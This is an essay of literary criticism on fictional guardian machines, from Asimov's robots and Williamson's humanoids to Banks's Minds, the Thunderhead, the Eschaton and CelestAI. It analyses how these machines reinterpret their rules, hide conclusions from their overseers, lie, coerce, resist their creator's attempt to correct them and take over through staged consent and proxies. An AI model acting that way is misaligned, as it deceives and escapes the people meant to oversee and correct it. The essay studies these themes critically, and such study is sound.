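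George Ten had sensibly asked for a second robot to guard against error, because he found it hard to abandon a line of thought once he had created it. But George Nine was built by the same engineers and used the same criteria, so his agreement proved very little. No person could correct them either, because Harriman had ordered George Ten not to mention the project to any human being, and the robots did not tell Harriman what they had concluded.

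They have already started to act on it through their advice. George Ten has proposed tiny robot animals, too simple to need the Three Laws, and Harriman has demonstrated a mechanical bird that catches fruit flies. Harriman hopes these creatures will get the public used to robots, so that people eventually accept humanlike ones. George Ten wants the same thing, but he is planning a society that will primarily protect robots like himself.

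The robots' reasoning is weakest where they turn Harriman's instruction to judge which human beings deserve obedience into a test of who is human. A robot that kept the definition of "human" fixed and ranked only the people within it would not have reached their conclusion. So the story shows only that Harriman's design allowed the robots to prefer themselves, not that any machine able to judge people must do so. In his notes to *The Complete Robot*, Asimov says that he adhered "strictly to the Three Laws" and that the result is clearly a Robot-as-Menace story, the kind he had set out to replace.

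In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), by contrast, humans decide who counts as human. Andrew Martin, a robot who wants to become human, asks a robot surgeon for an operation that will eventually kill him. The surgeon objects that it must not harm a human being, and Andrew replies that he, too, is a robot. He also reinterprets the Third Law, arguing that keeping his body alive at the cost of his aspirations would be the greater death. Rather than declare himself human, he campaigns for decades through lawsuits and a legislature that keeps refusing him, and he becomes a man only when the World President signs the act.

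### Widening "harm"

A robot that narrows its definition of "human" protects fewer people. Widening the definition of "harm" bans more kinds of injury, but it also gives robots more reasons to intervene, because the First Law requires them to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots treat risk as a form of harm. Men at a research station work for short periods near gamma rays, at doses that do them little harm, but the robots keep rushing in to rescue them. Officials respond by obtaining robots that may not injure people but need not save them. As Clarke recounts, such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it.

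In "Liar!" (1941), Herbie, a robot who can read minds, counts unhappiness as harm. To spare people disappointment, he tells them whatever they want to hear. He assures Calvin that a colleague loves her, when the man is about to marry somebody else. When she learns the truth, she is hurt far more than she would have been if Herbie had told her at the start.

Herbie also protects people's pride. Two senior scientists ask him for the solution to a technical problem, and he refuses because he sees that getting it from a machine would humiliate them. Calvin witnesses this, so her later guess that the Machines are keeping silent to spare humanity's pride is more reasonable. But the episode also shows how badly such protection can turn out, because Calvin herself breaks Herbie's mind by pointing out that he will hurt the two men whether he answers or not.

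Williamson's humanoids, who regard a great many ordinary activities as dangerous, take this kind of widening much further.

### What the Laws were for

According to Clarke, all these cases arise because robots cannot apply the Laws without judgement. Even Robbie, in Asimov's first robot story, has to decide that knocking the breath out of a little girl is better than letting a tractor hit her. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), Baley says cynically that a robot may not hurt anyone unless it can find a way to prove that doing so is for the person's "ultimate good after all". How a robot applies the Laws also depends on what it knows. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), one robot can add a chemical to a glass of milk and another can serve it, without either knowing that it is helping to poison somebody.

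Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories disprove the idea Asimov started with, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The first conclusion is convincing, but the stories are not enough to prove the second. They test only the Three Laws and a few variants, and the failure of those rules does not show that all others would fail.

Philosophers have also attacked the Laws for what they allow people to do to robots. Susan Leigh Anderson argued in 2008 that they are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics, whatever moral status robots have. In "The Bicentennial Man", two young men bully Andrew and talk of ordering him to take himself apart, and the Second Law obliges him to obey. Anderson thinks this is plainly wrong if Andrew has moral standing. She objects to it even if he doesn't, adapting Kant's argument about cruelty to animals to say that people who mistreat something so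 like a person may come to mistreat people too.

Some of this criticism holds Asimov to a standard he never set himself, since his plots depend on the Laws' flaws. Jung, in *Our AI Overlord*, takes the moral of "Runaround" to be that imperfect safeguards are better than none and that engineers can repair them. That is less reassuring when the fault is in a robot's idea of a human being and the robot doesn't reveal it, because engineers may not notice the problem as easily as the two in "Runaround", who can see their robot running in circles on Mercury.

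Asimov's comparison of the First Law with the guard on a circular saw has a similar limit. The guard doesn't need to recognise a finger to protect it, but the First Law works only in a machine that can recognise people and injuries, and such a machine may classify them in ways its makers did not expect.

Googe (2017), in *I Ought to be Thy Adam*, thinks Asimov meant the Laws as a practical code of behaviour for humans as well as robots, not just as a safety device. Calvin supports this reading in "Evidence", where she says that someone who obeys the Laws may be a robot or may "simply be a very good man". A good man also has to decide what counts as harm, but he could not have ended an argument with Vasilia as Giskard did, by putting her to sleep and altering her memory.

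## How do Williamson's humanoids take over by service and consent?

In "With Folded Hands", the humanoids take over the town of Two Rivers mainly by offering free help. People accept it one at a time, and each acceptance makes it harder for others to refuse. Underhill, who sells rival machines, never signs the humanoids' contract but loses his business anyway. By the end he tells a humanoid that he is perfectly happy, because he fears it will operate on his brain if he isn't.

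In *Doorway Into Time*, an anthology that reprints Williamson's story, Moskowitz (1966) recalls that the editor John W. Campbell wanted science fiction about how technological change would affect everyday behaviour. The story fits that aim. It takes place mostly in offices, a kitchen and a shabby apartment over a garage, and for a long time the conquest looks like ordinary business.

### The free trial and the form

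Underhill's first meeting with a humanoid is a sales pitch. The machine gives him a booklet that ends with an order form for a free trial, with no down payment. The pictures show a young woman toiling at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, then enjoying herself while humanoids do the work. Underhill throws the booklet on the floor. As he leaves, the humanoid says it will call at his office the next day to discuss liquidating his business, and will offer his wife a free trial too.

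The next morning a humanoid is waiting in Underhill's office with a document that would assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. He calls this blackmail. The machine assures him that humanoids are "incapable of any crime" and that the assignment is only a legal formality. When he says he won't give up his business, it replies that he has "no choice, really".

Both statements can be true. The humanoid doesn't threaten to hurt Underhill or forge his signature, and it even suggests that he consult his own lawyer. It expects his business to collapse because the humanoids are sending a machine to every home in the city, and it predicts that most people will be glad to sign once they have tried one. Unlike a blackmailer, the humanoids don't need Underhill to give in, because they can get his business whether he signs or not.

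### Other people's choices

Underhill discovers over the rest of that day that the humanoid was right. One of his salesmen calls to quit, because he has a humanoid of his own and it says he no longer has to work. A customer wants a refund on an android she bought the week before. She admits that it works as guaranteed, but she has now seen a humanoid.

Then the bank calls Underhill. The humanoids have filed a statement of their assets there and deposited a large sum to cover their local obligations. This is what a responsible company would do, but it also shows the cashier how rich Underhill's competitor is. The cashier refuses Underhill another loan and warns him that the bank will start bankruptcy proceedings if he can't pay his debts. Late that afternoon, two humanoids deliver a shipment of androids he can no longer sell and politely ask him for a receipt. They are making the delivery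 because the owners of the trucking company have already signed.

Everyone involved acts within their rights. A salesman can quit, and a bank can stop lending to a firm it expects to fail. Underhill's agency was also in trouble before the humanoids arrived, and a human competitor with a better product might have put it out of business just as quickly.

Unlike a human competitor, the humanoids leave Underhill nothing else to do. He spends his last cash on a stock of toys and novelties, then finds that the humanoids are giving toys away. He tries to lease out his premises, but nobody is starting a business. Asimov's Vrasayana could at least take a job with the rival who ruined him, whereas the humanoids employ no people.

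The townspeople's consent is therefore real, but it also affects people who haven't consented. Suppose a town has a hundred households and the android agency needs fifty of them as customers. If sixty switch to humanoids, the other forty lose the agency too. Nobody has to force the forty, and the sixty may not realise they are deciding for anyone else.

The law continues to operate during the takeover. When Underhill returns to the bank, humanoids are sitting at the desks. One tells him that the bank is filing for his involuntary bankruptcy and that a voluntary assignment would make things easier. He refuses. The case takes only a few days because all the judges and lawyers already have humanoid assistants. The court lets him keep his house and car, and then a gang of humanoids arrives with eviction orders and a bulldozer.

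By this point, the legal safeguards offer little protection, because a single brain on the planet Wing IV controls all the humanoids, including the banker who starts the case, the judge's assistants, and the crew that knocks down the building. Underhill could still consult a lawyer, as advised, but that brain would be assisting the lawyer too.

The humanoids replace the police in the same way. On that first day, Underhill drives through a stop light, and a humanoid pulls him over. It explains that it is helping the police "temporarily", and only asks him to drive safely. The word is misleading, because the humanoid also tells him that the town will need no police once machines supervise everybody, and that every car will eventually have a humanoid driver. Later, Underhill's wife Aurora is no longer allowed to drive, and a humanoid drives him home from the hospital in his own car.

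### Inside the house

Aurora accepts the free trial while her husband, Underhill, is at work. When he orders the humanoid out, it treats her invitation as binding on the whole family and says it cannot leave unless she asks it to. She doesn't want it to go, because it has cleaned the house, given their daughter a music lesson and done Aurora's hair, and it is now cooking dinner. Underhill gives in when she starts to cry.

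The invitation is also permanent. Later, Underhill finds Aurora in tears again. The humanoids have stopped her cooking because stoves are hot. They have taken away her needles and her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and now they won't let her eat sweets. She says she hates them and asks her husband whether they can ever get rid of them. A humanoid at his elbow answers that its function is to serve all men forever. She hasn't asked the humanoid itself to leave, but its reply makes it fairly clear that it would refuse.

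The humanoids stop being subtle at this point. Until the eviction, they get their way largely through the decisions of customers, employees and bankers, which fits the definition of steering. In Underhill's home, they take away his ten-year-old son Frank's football, pocketknife and skates, and when Frank tries to run away, a humanoid brings him back. They also fit doors, windows and taps that only a machine can operate, so Underhill has to call a humanoid to let him into the bathroom. He is still free not to sign the form.

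The humanoids work on his house even though he refuses to sign. They add a second storey in one night and tell him that everything is part of the free trial. Signing would mainly get him more humanoids, since people who sign have priority for a full household staff.

Only one of the family's losses is still subtle. Underhill's daughter Gay wants to be a great musician, and the humanoids have replaced her human teachers. She plays better than before, but one evening she announces that she is giving up the violin, saying she could never be as good as the humanoids, however hard she practises. No humanoid has told her to stop, and she still has her violin.

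The humanoids had been using force on other planets long before they reached Two Rivers. Sledge, the old man who rents the apartment over the garage, tells Underhill that on Wing IV many people needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they were happy under the Prime Directive. The townspeople know nothing about this when they fill in their order forms. The humanoids start with a free trial because it causes the least trouble, but it does not limit what they will do.

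### The wording of the Prime Directive

The first duty in the Prime Directive is to serve, which the humanoids take to mean doing everything that can be done for a person, rather than only what the person wants done. When Underhill asks for door knobs, a humanoid tells him that people don't need to open doors, because its service includes every task.

The humanoids also obey orders to fetch, carry, or telephone a doctor, but they refuse any order that would expose someone to danger or interfere with their service. Because they see danger nearly everywhere, they obey very few orders that matter. They object to wooden blocks because the blocks are too hard and might have splinters, and they won't let Aurora have sweets because even a little extra weight shortens a person's life expectancy.

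The directive doesn't rank "guard" and "obey", but "guard" can still override "obey". Almost any order carries some risk, and the directive sets no level below which a machine should ignore risk. A machine that weighed the risk against the person's wishes would sometimes obey. But if any risk is enough to cancel an order, guarding takes priority whenever the two conflict. Astounding Science Fiction printed a line under the story's title that described serving and obeying mankind as good and protecting it as destructive. Sledge, who wrote the directive, admits he never meant the machines to apply it so thoroughly.

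The humanoids also keep promising happiness, which the directive doesn't mention. Sledge says he built their reaction system to ensure people's happiness as well as their safety, so this goal may come from that system rather than the directive. Or the humanoids may count unhappiness as harm, as Asimov's Herbie does. Either way, they have a reason to treat resentment as a condition to cure.

The humanoids may injure a person only to prevent a greater injury to another, and this exception is just as flexible. It would allow force against a man who tried to shoot Sledge, but not an operation done purely for the patient's own happiness, since nobody else would be in danger. Yet the humanoids have performed many such operations.

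The humanoids could reconcile brain surgery with the rule against injury in two ways. They might regard the surgery as treatment rather than injury. Or they might argue that anyone who opposes them endangers all the people they protect, so operating on that person prevents a greater injury to others. The exception for preventing greater injury doesn't specify how likely that injury must be, or who should weigh it against the injury done to prevent it. It also has no equivalent of Susan Calvin's assurance that Asimov's Machines can do only minimal harm.

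### Sledge's design

Sledge made the Prime Directive impossible to change because he was afraid of what people would do with his machines. About sixty years earlier, while teaching atomic theory at a small college on Wing IV, he published a few pages of mathematics without realising that they described a weapon. Other scientists worked that out, and the war that followed destroyed most life on the planet in less than a year. Sledge spent the war designing military machines, and afterwards he wanted to build machines that would repair the damage and that nobody could use for war or crime.

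Some politicians and soldiers wanted machines without such restrictions so they could loot other planets. Sledge escaped to an island continent where the war had killed everyone and built the humanoids and their shared brain, Humanoid Central. By then he trusted machines more than people, and he based the brain's circuits on the directive and designed them to protect it from all human interference.

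Sledge had good reason to prevent anyone from changing his machines' orders, since the people he knew to be interested in doing so wanted to use the machines as an army. But the precaution also prevented him from correcting the mistake he later found. He had made things worse by helping with the takeover, spending years at Central planning ways to introduce the humanoids "with a minimum of confusion and opposition". When Underhill hears this, he says he has encountered those methods.

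Sledge discovered his mistake when a stranger broke into his office and shot at him, shouting that he had come to set men free. The humanoids seized the man and operated on him. He woke with a silly grin, whispering that he liked the humanoids because they made people happy. Sledge then toured the planet to find out why anyone would hate his machines, and found people with nothing to do. The humanoids had banned science because laboratories can produce dangerous things, and scholarship had become pointless because the humanoids could answer any question.

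He went back to change the directive, believing he was safe because he had built in an order that the humanoids must not interfere with his freedom of action, enter any place where he was, or touch him, unless he specifically asked. But they followed him into the tower, overpowered him and put him on a ship. His immunity ranked below the directive, so it did not protect him when he tried to change the directive.

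Sledge still had some protection from the humanoids. He tried three times to return to Wing IV and destroy Central, and the last time, the humanoids captured his ship. They erased his companions' unhappy memories and dangerous intentions but let him go. Nearly fifty years after leaving Wing IV, he can still keep them out of his apartment in Two Rivers. He even walks through Underhill's kitchen with him to retrieve some tools the humanoids have confiscated, and the humanoid washing dishes at the sink doesn't stop them.

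The humanoids can still hurt Sledge without touching him. He had expected to live on royalties from his patents, but when the humanoids shut down business in the capital, his lawyers closed their practice and returned what was left of his deposit. There is no sign that the humanoids were targeting him, but the order not to interfere with his freedom didn't stop them from closing the firm he depended on.

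The humanoids also gain something valuable from leaving Sledge alone. In the apartment, he and Underhill build a device that should destroy Wing IV by turning the hydrogen in its seas into helium. When they switch it on, nothing happens. A humanoid breaks the lock on the apartment door, disconnects the device, and explains that Central is protected by a kind of screen the humanoids learned about from the man who tried to shoot Sledge. It says they have always known about the device and let Sledge finish it because they will need the process when the heavy metals for their power plants run low.

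This is the story's best example of steering. Sledge had told Underhill that the humanoids are not creative, but they obtain an invention from Sledge, who hates them, by letting him work. He makes every decision himself and believes he is fighting them. The humanoid says only that they allowed the work, so they may not have planned it from the start.

### Sledge's surrender

Sledge has a bad heart, and the news makes him collapse. Underhill tells the humanoid to fetch a doctor. It refuses because the danger to the directive has passed and Sledge's immunity applies again, so it may neither help nor hinder him. Underhill then asks it to call the doctor for himself, and it agrees at once.

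Sledge thinks there is no time for this. He gasps that he is giving up his immunity and wants the machines to help him. The humanoid asks whether he accepts its "total service", and the machines come in only after he whispers that he does. They give him an injection and carry him away.

The humanoid is very careful to get Sledge's permission, but the rule that has kept him free now requires the machines to let him die unless he gives up its protection. He is also agreeing to far more than emergency treatment. The next day he is sitting up in hospital, cheerful, with bandages on the back of his head, and has forgotten that he invented the humanoids. When one of them tells Underhill that they have removed a benign tumour that made Sledge imagine he had created them and disliked the Prime Directive, Underhill realises that the machines have learned to lie.

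After Sledge collapses, a humanoid tells Underhill that he must accept total service without further delay, and he says, "All right." On the drive back from the hospital, the humanoid notices him shaking and asks what is wrong. He answers that everything is wonderful under the Prime Directive and that it won't have to operate on him. He doesn't mean it, but if he admitted that, the humanoids might operate on him to make him believe it.

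### The novel and its disputed ending

Williamson wrote the sequel, *The Humanoids*, because Campbell asked for one. It ran as a serial in *Astounding* from March to May 1948 and came out as a book in 1949, according to Schlock Value's *The Humanoids*. Its main character is Clay Forester, a scientist at a weapons laboratory on another planet that the humanoids take over.

In *Humanoids* (Williamson, 1949), the machines approach a government this time. At a meeting with the planet's president and his advisers, an officer called Major Steel throws off his disguise and turns out to be a humanoid. It calls the major "a useful fiction" that let the humanoids watch a military crisis develop and offer their help in time. Their agents have been preparing for ten years, and their ships are already close.

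The humanoid describes the terms as simple formal arrangements. The government must open its spaceports immediately, let humanoid agents monitor communications and inspect military sites, and hand over all its weapons on an agreed date. The defence minister objects that the law protects workers from competition by such machines and that an election is coming. The humanoid tells him not to worry about the labour vote, because there will be no more labour.

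As in Two Rivers, the humanoids ask for formal agreement when refusing would be very hard. The government can accept their terms or risk a catastrophic war. But here they begin with a deception, whereas in the earlier story Underhill catches them lying only at the end. The humanoid also promises that its kind never injure anyone. Williamson later told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that people who resisted were drugged into something like childlike robots.

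Readers disagree about how the novel ends. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* contrasts the chilling conclusion of "With Folded Hands" with the novel's "more hopeful complexion". In his interview with Williamson, McCaffery assumes that people defeat the robots with psychic powers and asks whether this was Campbell's idea. Williamson says Campbell suggested it after reading about Joseph Rhine's experiments on such powers at Duke University. Williamson read Rhine's books and, for a few days, was half persuaded that the powers might be real.

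But Williamson originally planned a tragedy in which the humanoids would acquire the psychic powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone completely. He would have told the ending from the point of view of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy.

This plan helps to explain the disagreement, because a narrator whose mind the humanoids have altered may sound like one who has good reason to be content. In "With Folded Hands", Sledge's praise for the humanoids is horrifying because Underhill, who knew him before the operation, hears it. Without somebody like Underhill, readers have only the happy person's own account. Williamson's plan supports the darker reading of the novel but can't settle the matter, since he agreed that the published ending was ambiguous. He told Tibbetts that the original story had made the same point more effectively.

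Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell, and it remained his favourite. He told McCaffery that his overprotected childhood had been "a sort of psychological trap", because he loved the people protecting him and so could not hate them. Underhill is in a similar position, because the humanoids are never angry or cruel to him, and his wife at first wants them to stay.

In the 1983 interview with Tibbetts, Williamson also described the humanoids as a metaphor for a society that increasingly limits individual freedom as technology comes to drive it. But he told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control, and that he understood his mother's good intentions.

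## How do later fictional machines get around bans on force, contact and acting without consent?

Williamson's humanoids ask for a signature on an assignment form, but they can take over a house without one. Later writers gave their machines limits that are harder to ignore. The Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture avoid coercion and refuse to read people's thoughts. Neal Shusterman's Thunderhead may not interfere with the scythes, the only people allowed to kill. Charles Stross's Eschaton announces one prohibition and otherwise leaves humanity alone. CelestAI, in Iceman's *My Little Pony* fan fiction, may not upload anybody's mind without consent.

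All four machines still get much of what they want. They usually find a person who can do what they are forbidden to do, or change someone's situation until that person chooses what the machines want.

### The Culture and its game player

The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people. Most of them live on artificial worlds called Orbitals, which the Minds run along with the starships. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) says that nothing there is compulsory and that it has manners instead of laws. If people behave badly, others stop speaking to them or inviting them to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

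The Culture's ban on force is a custom, and it has exceptions. A megalomaniac may take a starship to a backward planet and try to become its god, but Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, is just as free to follow and stop him. Contact's covert branch, Special Circumstances, does the work that the rest of the Culture would rather not think about.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), Special Circumstances wants Jernau Morat Gurgeh, a famous player of board games, to make a long journey, but won't explain why unless he agrees to go. While he is deciding, he plays a talented girl and has a chance at a perfect win, which nobody in the Culture has ever achieved. Mawhrin-Skel, a drone that Special Circumstances has supposedly expelled for its unstable personality, offers to help him cheat. He accepts but still misses the perfect win. The drone has recorded everything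 and threatens to expose him unless he takes the mission and asks for the drone's reinstatement in return.

The Culture's mildness makes the blackmail more effective. Gurgeh has no money to lose and nobody will put him in prison, but his society punishes people through their reputations. The threat is frightening because his standing as a player is most of his life.

EBSCO's *The Culture Series by Iain Banks* summarises Gurgeh's story. He travels to the Empire of Azad, which chooses its emperor through a game so complicated that it models the whole society. A library drone called Flere-Imsaho goes with him as translator and adviser. Gurgeh survives bribes and attempts on his life and reaches the final against the emperor, Nicosar. He realises only then that Contact sent him to discredit the game, and the empire with it. Nicosar sees that he is going to lose, tries to burn Gurgeh to death,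 and dies himself. The end of the book reveals that Flere-Imsaho was Mawhrin-Skel in disguise.

So Special Circumstances supplied both the invitation and the reason Gurgeh couldn't refuse it. He saw an honest offer from an official body and a threat from a resentful outcast, and had no way of knowing that Special Circumstances was behind both. Everyone would have recognised an open threat from a Mind as coercion. The disguised threat was coercion too, which makes this a doubtful case of steering. The step before the threat is a better example, because the drone offered a vain man something he badly wanted and didn't force him to cheat.

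The drone goes on managing him in Azad by choosing when to show him what is really happening there. When he is losing an important match, it takes him through the slums and shows him secret broadcasts in which the ruling class watches people being tortured. He then goes back to the board and wins.

### Mind-reading, and a language designed by machines

The Minds can read people's thoughts, but nearly all of them regard this as a disgusting violation. The exception in *Excession* (1996) is a ship named *Grey Area*, which other ships call by an obscene nickname. In one scene it visits an elderly retired officer who took part in a genocide that his country has covered up. It searches his memory for evidence, then gives him dreams in which he suffers what his victims suffered, until he dies.

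*Grey Area* thinks it is doing justice. The other Minds shun it but don't stop it, and later it carries a Culture diplomat to a meeting that some of them have arranged.

A group of Minds in the same novel gets around another Culture custom, its reluctance to start wars. They are appalled by the Affront, a species that is cruel for fun, but the Affront has done nothing to justify an attack. So they let it get hold of a store of old Culture warships when it has something to gain by using them. The Affront chooses war, as they expected. Other Minds uncover the plot, which at least suggests that some of the Culture's machines take its customs seriously.

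The Culture's taboo on reading or rewriting minds does not cover teaching a child to speak. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, points to Marain, the Culture's language, which Minds invented to shape the thinking of its speakers. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that Gurgeh's personality is changing after a long time speaking the language of Azad. Gurgeh goes back to speaking Marain for a while, and soon afterwards realises that he is playing "as the Culture", with his pieces arranged in a loose network that has no commander.

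The order of events fits the idea that Marain changed how Gurgeh played, but doesn't prove it, because by then he had also studied the game for years and seen what Azad was like. If the language is a means of control, it is an imperfect one, since according to Banks not everyone in the Culture speaks it and plenty of outsiders do. It is also very hard to object to, because nobody chooses their first language, whatever its origin.

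### Is the Culture a utopia?

In a CNN interview that Jacobs quotes, Banks said that he would love to live in the Culture and that it was his "secular heaven".

Banks's case is partly political. In his notes, he defends planned economies against markets, but says a good one needs the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of its citizens in setting the goals. Asimov's Machines plan the world's economy without such participation. In the Culture, anyone can call a ballot on any issue, and everyone affected by the result, human or machine, has one vote. When the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted separately, and those that opposed the war broke away and declared themselves neutral. That split is better evidence of freedom than the votes are, because a population thoroughly managed by machines would be unlikely to divide over something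 so important.

But the votes have limits. The Mind or other computer at the hub of an Orbital usually carries out the decisions, and the humans involved are mostly liaison officers. Banks says that even the most arrogant starship will "at least pretend to listen" when its passengers suggest a detour.

Jacobs is more troubled by what the Culture does to its neighbours. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), a Special Circumstances agent explains that the ordinary rules of right and wrong break down in her work. When her listener remarks that this might be an excuse for bad behaviour, she concedes that it might, but says that at least her side needs an excuse. Jacobs calls this the liberal conscience soothing itself.

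His best example comes from *Look to Windward* (2000). The Chelgrians, who are descended from predators, have a strict caste system, and Contact decides that it is holding them back. It secretly encourages a movement for equality, which leads to a civil war that kills billions. The Culture then admits what it did. Contact doesn't have to break a rule against force, since the Chelgrians do the fighting.

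Jacobs asks why such intelligent machines failed to see it coming. He thinks either Banks was careless or the Minds can predict only people "who speak their language and use their drugs". The second explanation goes a little far, because people's own glands release the drugs on command and the Minds do not hand them out. A simpler possibility is that people in the Culture are easy to predict just because life there gives them little to fight about.

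*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) goes further and argues that the Minds control the Culture's own citizens. Its author, who enjoys reading novels against their obvious meaning, points out that these citizens are strangely alike. Gurgeh counts as an oddity because he is competitive and doesn't care much for other people, but Earth is full of men like him. The Culture seems to have no sociopaths, and recruits an outsider when it needs one. Nobody raises an army of clones, though the technology would allow it. The author suspects that the Minds made people alike through genetic changes, and regards the humans as something close to pets.

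Some of this evidence is weak. The essay puts the Culture's population five orders of magnitude above Earth's, but thirty trillion is only about four thousand times Earth's eight billion. Banks also mentions murderers and megalomaniacs, so the Culture is not quite as uniform as the essay describes. One example, a ship that a reader couldn't find in the novels, had to be deleted from the essay because an AI had made it up.

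Banks more or less agreed about genetics, though. He told *Wired* in 1996 that the people of the Culture had altered their inheritance to make themselves "relatively sane and rational". The disagreement is about who decided this. The change resembles vaccination if people chose it for their own children. But if Minds arranged it, they influenced people in a way that a ban on force or mind-reading wouldn't cover, because it was complete before those people were born. The novels don't show anyone making the decision, so readers can believe either version.

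*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* also calls Special Circumstances a sham, arguing that the Minds could build artificial bodies that would be better agents than any human, so human agents must be an affectation or propaganda. Banks partly concedes this too, saying that people with no problems left would find life rather empty and need Contact's good works to feel useful, if only at second hand. But Gurgeh's mission needed a living player, because the empire of Azad would have learned little about itself from losing to a machine. Its emperor lost instead to a man who had taken up the game only a few years before.

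### The Thunderhead and the people it may not help

After writing several dystopias for teenagers, Shusterman wanted his next series to show a perfect world and its consequences. In *Scythe* (2016) and *Thunderhead* (2018), medicine has abolished natural death, and a kind and competent AI called the Thunderhead governs the Earth. To keep the population down, an order of humans called scythes chooses people to kill. The founders did not want a machine deciding who should die, so they made the scythes fully independent of the Thunderhead, which may not interfere in their affairs or speak to them.

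The Thunderhead is under the strictest ban on interference in any of these stories. It discovers that somebody is planning to kill two scythes, one of them the heroine, Citra, but it cannot warn them. It can't send its own officials either, because they act in its name.

The Thunderhead can still talk to Greyson Tolliver, a student training to become one of its officials. His parents are neglectful, and he grew up with the Thunderhead as his closest companion. One of its agents calls him in and lets him know about the danger to the scythes, but nobody orders him to do anything. Greyson goes to the place, stops the scythes' car, and saves them from the explosives in the road.

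The Thunderhead has obeyed the letter of the rule. It has not touched a scythe or spoken to one, and Greyson made his own decision. But the Thunderhead picked Greyson, whom it knew better than anyone else did, and it could be fairly sure what a lonely, decent boy who loved it would do with that information.

Greyson then loses his place at the academy, and the Thunderhead classifies him as "unsavory", the official label for troublemakers. Under its own laws, it cannot speak to unsavories, which for Greyson is like losing a parent. But the people who want to kill Citra look for helpers among the unsavories, so he is soon in a position to find one of the plotters. The Thunderhead has put an agent inside the plot even though it cannot give him instructions.

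At the end of the novel, a corrupt scythe sinks the island where the leaders of the scythedom meet, and the Thunderhead can only watch. It responds by declaring everyone on Earth unsavory except Greyson, whom it restores to good standing. From then on, it speaks only to him.

The Thunderhead uses a different method here from sending Greyson to the road. The law requires it to be silent towards unsavories, but the Thunderhead decides who is unsavory. It can therefore obey the law while withdrawing its company from billions of people who have relied on it all their lives. Asimov's George Nine and George Ten also controlled who belonged to the category their rules depended on when they decided that they counted as human.

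The Thunderhead's silence also raises Greyson's standing. In the sequel, *The Toll* (2019), people treat him as a holy man because only he can tell them what the Thunderhead thinks. Though forbidden to rule the scythes, the machine has given enormous influence to a young man who is devoted to it and is not a scythe.

Shusterman plainly likes the Thunderhead. Between chapters he includes its reflections, which show it as patient with humanity and frustrated by its own limits. Williamson wanted readers to be frightened when the humanoids got past Sledge's protections, but Shusterman's readers are likely to cheer when the Thunderhead gets around the rule that restricts it, because that rule protects murderers.

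### The Eschaton and its one commandment

In Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), the machine openly imposes a ban on humans. The Eschaton, an artificial superintelligence, appears in the twenty-first century and at once removes nine-tenths of the Earth's population. It scatters them across thousands of light years and thousands of years into the past, according to a review in Strange Horizons. On each of their new worlds it leaves a monument with a message, reported in a Fourmilab review. The Eschaton says that it is descended from humans and is not their god, and gives them one order, "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone", followed by "Or else."

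Violating causality means travelling or sending information into the past. Under relativity, anyone who can travel faster than light could arrive before they left. An enemy could then go back and prevent the Eschaton from coming into existence, so the Eschaton allows faster-than-light travel but not time travel. It has hit some disobedient planets with objects moving at close to the speed of light, and in the worst cases it blows up a star and kills all life nearby. Otherwise it mostly leaves people to develop as they like.

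The Eschaton is only loosely a guardian machine. Its commandment protects the Eschaton itself, and it moved billions of people without asking their permission. It is also willing to use the past for its own purposes.

The plot follows a government that tries to get around the commandment. The New Republic, which keeps most of its people at a nineteenth-century level of technology, loses touch with a colony after visitors called the Festival begin giving people anything they ask for in exchange for stories. It sends a fleet, and its admirals plan a route through time to reach the colony much sooner than they otherwise could. Glenn (2021), in *Best 2003 Adventures (3)*, points out that this would certainly lead the Eschaton to punish the New Republic.

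Two people from Earth are aboard. Officially, Martin Springfield is an engineer who maintains the drive, and Rachel Mansour is an arms inspector from the United Nations. Martin also works for a contact he calls Herman, who works for the Eschaton. On Herman's instructions, he puts a tiny error into the drive. The fleet makes its long detour and arrives later than the admirals intended, so their plan to use time travel fails and they don't know why.

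Nobody had forbidden the Eschaton to act openly, and it could have destroyed the New Republic's home planet, as the monument warned. Instead, sabotage by one engineer achieves the same purpose and spares everyone who lives there. In this story, covert interference is much kinder than open interference, and a rule that banned only secret agents would still have allowed the Eschaton to use supernovas.

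The Eschaton also gets help from people who do not work for it, such as Rachel. According to Fourmilab, her job is to check that nobody uses Earth's technology in a way that would draw the Eschaton's attention. The United Nations enforces the commandment because it fears the penalty. Rachel tries to recruit Martin, who is already doing what she wants for somebody else.

Herman returns in the sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), as the invisible friend a girl named Wednesday has had since childhood. He teaches her skills that turn out to be a spy's. Like Greyson, she trusts the voice because it has always been there. Unlike Martin, neither of them took the job as an adult who understood it.

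In an online discussion, Lebkowsky (2003), *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, Stross gives practical reasons for inventing the Eschaton. It got him past the singularity, the point after which superhuman machines would make the future impossible to imagine, and it let him have faster-than-light ships without breaking cause and effect. He used the New Republic to attack a kind of conservatism that treats most people as fit only to be led. Asked how plausible the book was, he answered "not very", partly because it needs such a powerful force to hold everything together. So it would be a mistake to read the Eschaton as his considered opinion about how a superintelligence would treat people.

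### CelestAI and the right to say no

Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal" (2012) is about a rule that many people would choose first, a ban on acting without consent. Hanna, an AI expert who runs a games company, makes an online game based on *My Little Pony*. The pony princess who runs the game is a real AI, CelestAI, built to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". TV Tropes, a fan wiki, quotes her promise that it will all be "completely consensual".

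CelestAI soon works out that she can satisfy people best if they live inside the game. To put them there she must upload them, which destroys the brain and copies the mind into her computers. Hanna has made it impossible for her to upload anyone without their agreement. CelestAI never breaks this rule, and by the end of the story she has uploaded nearly everybody.

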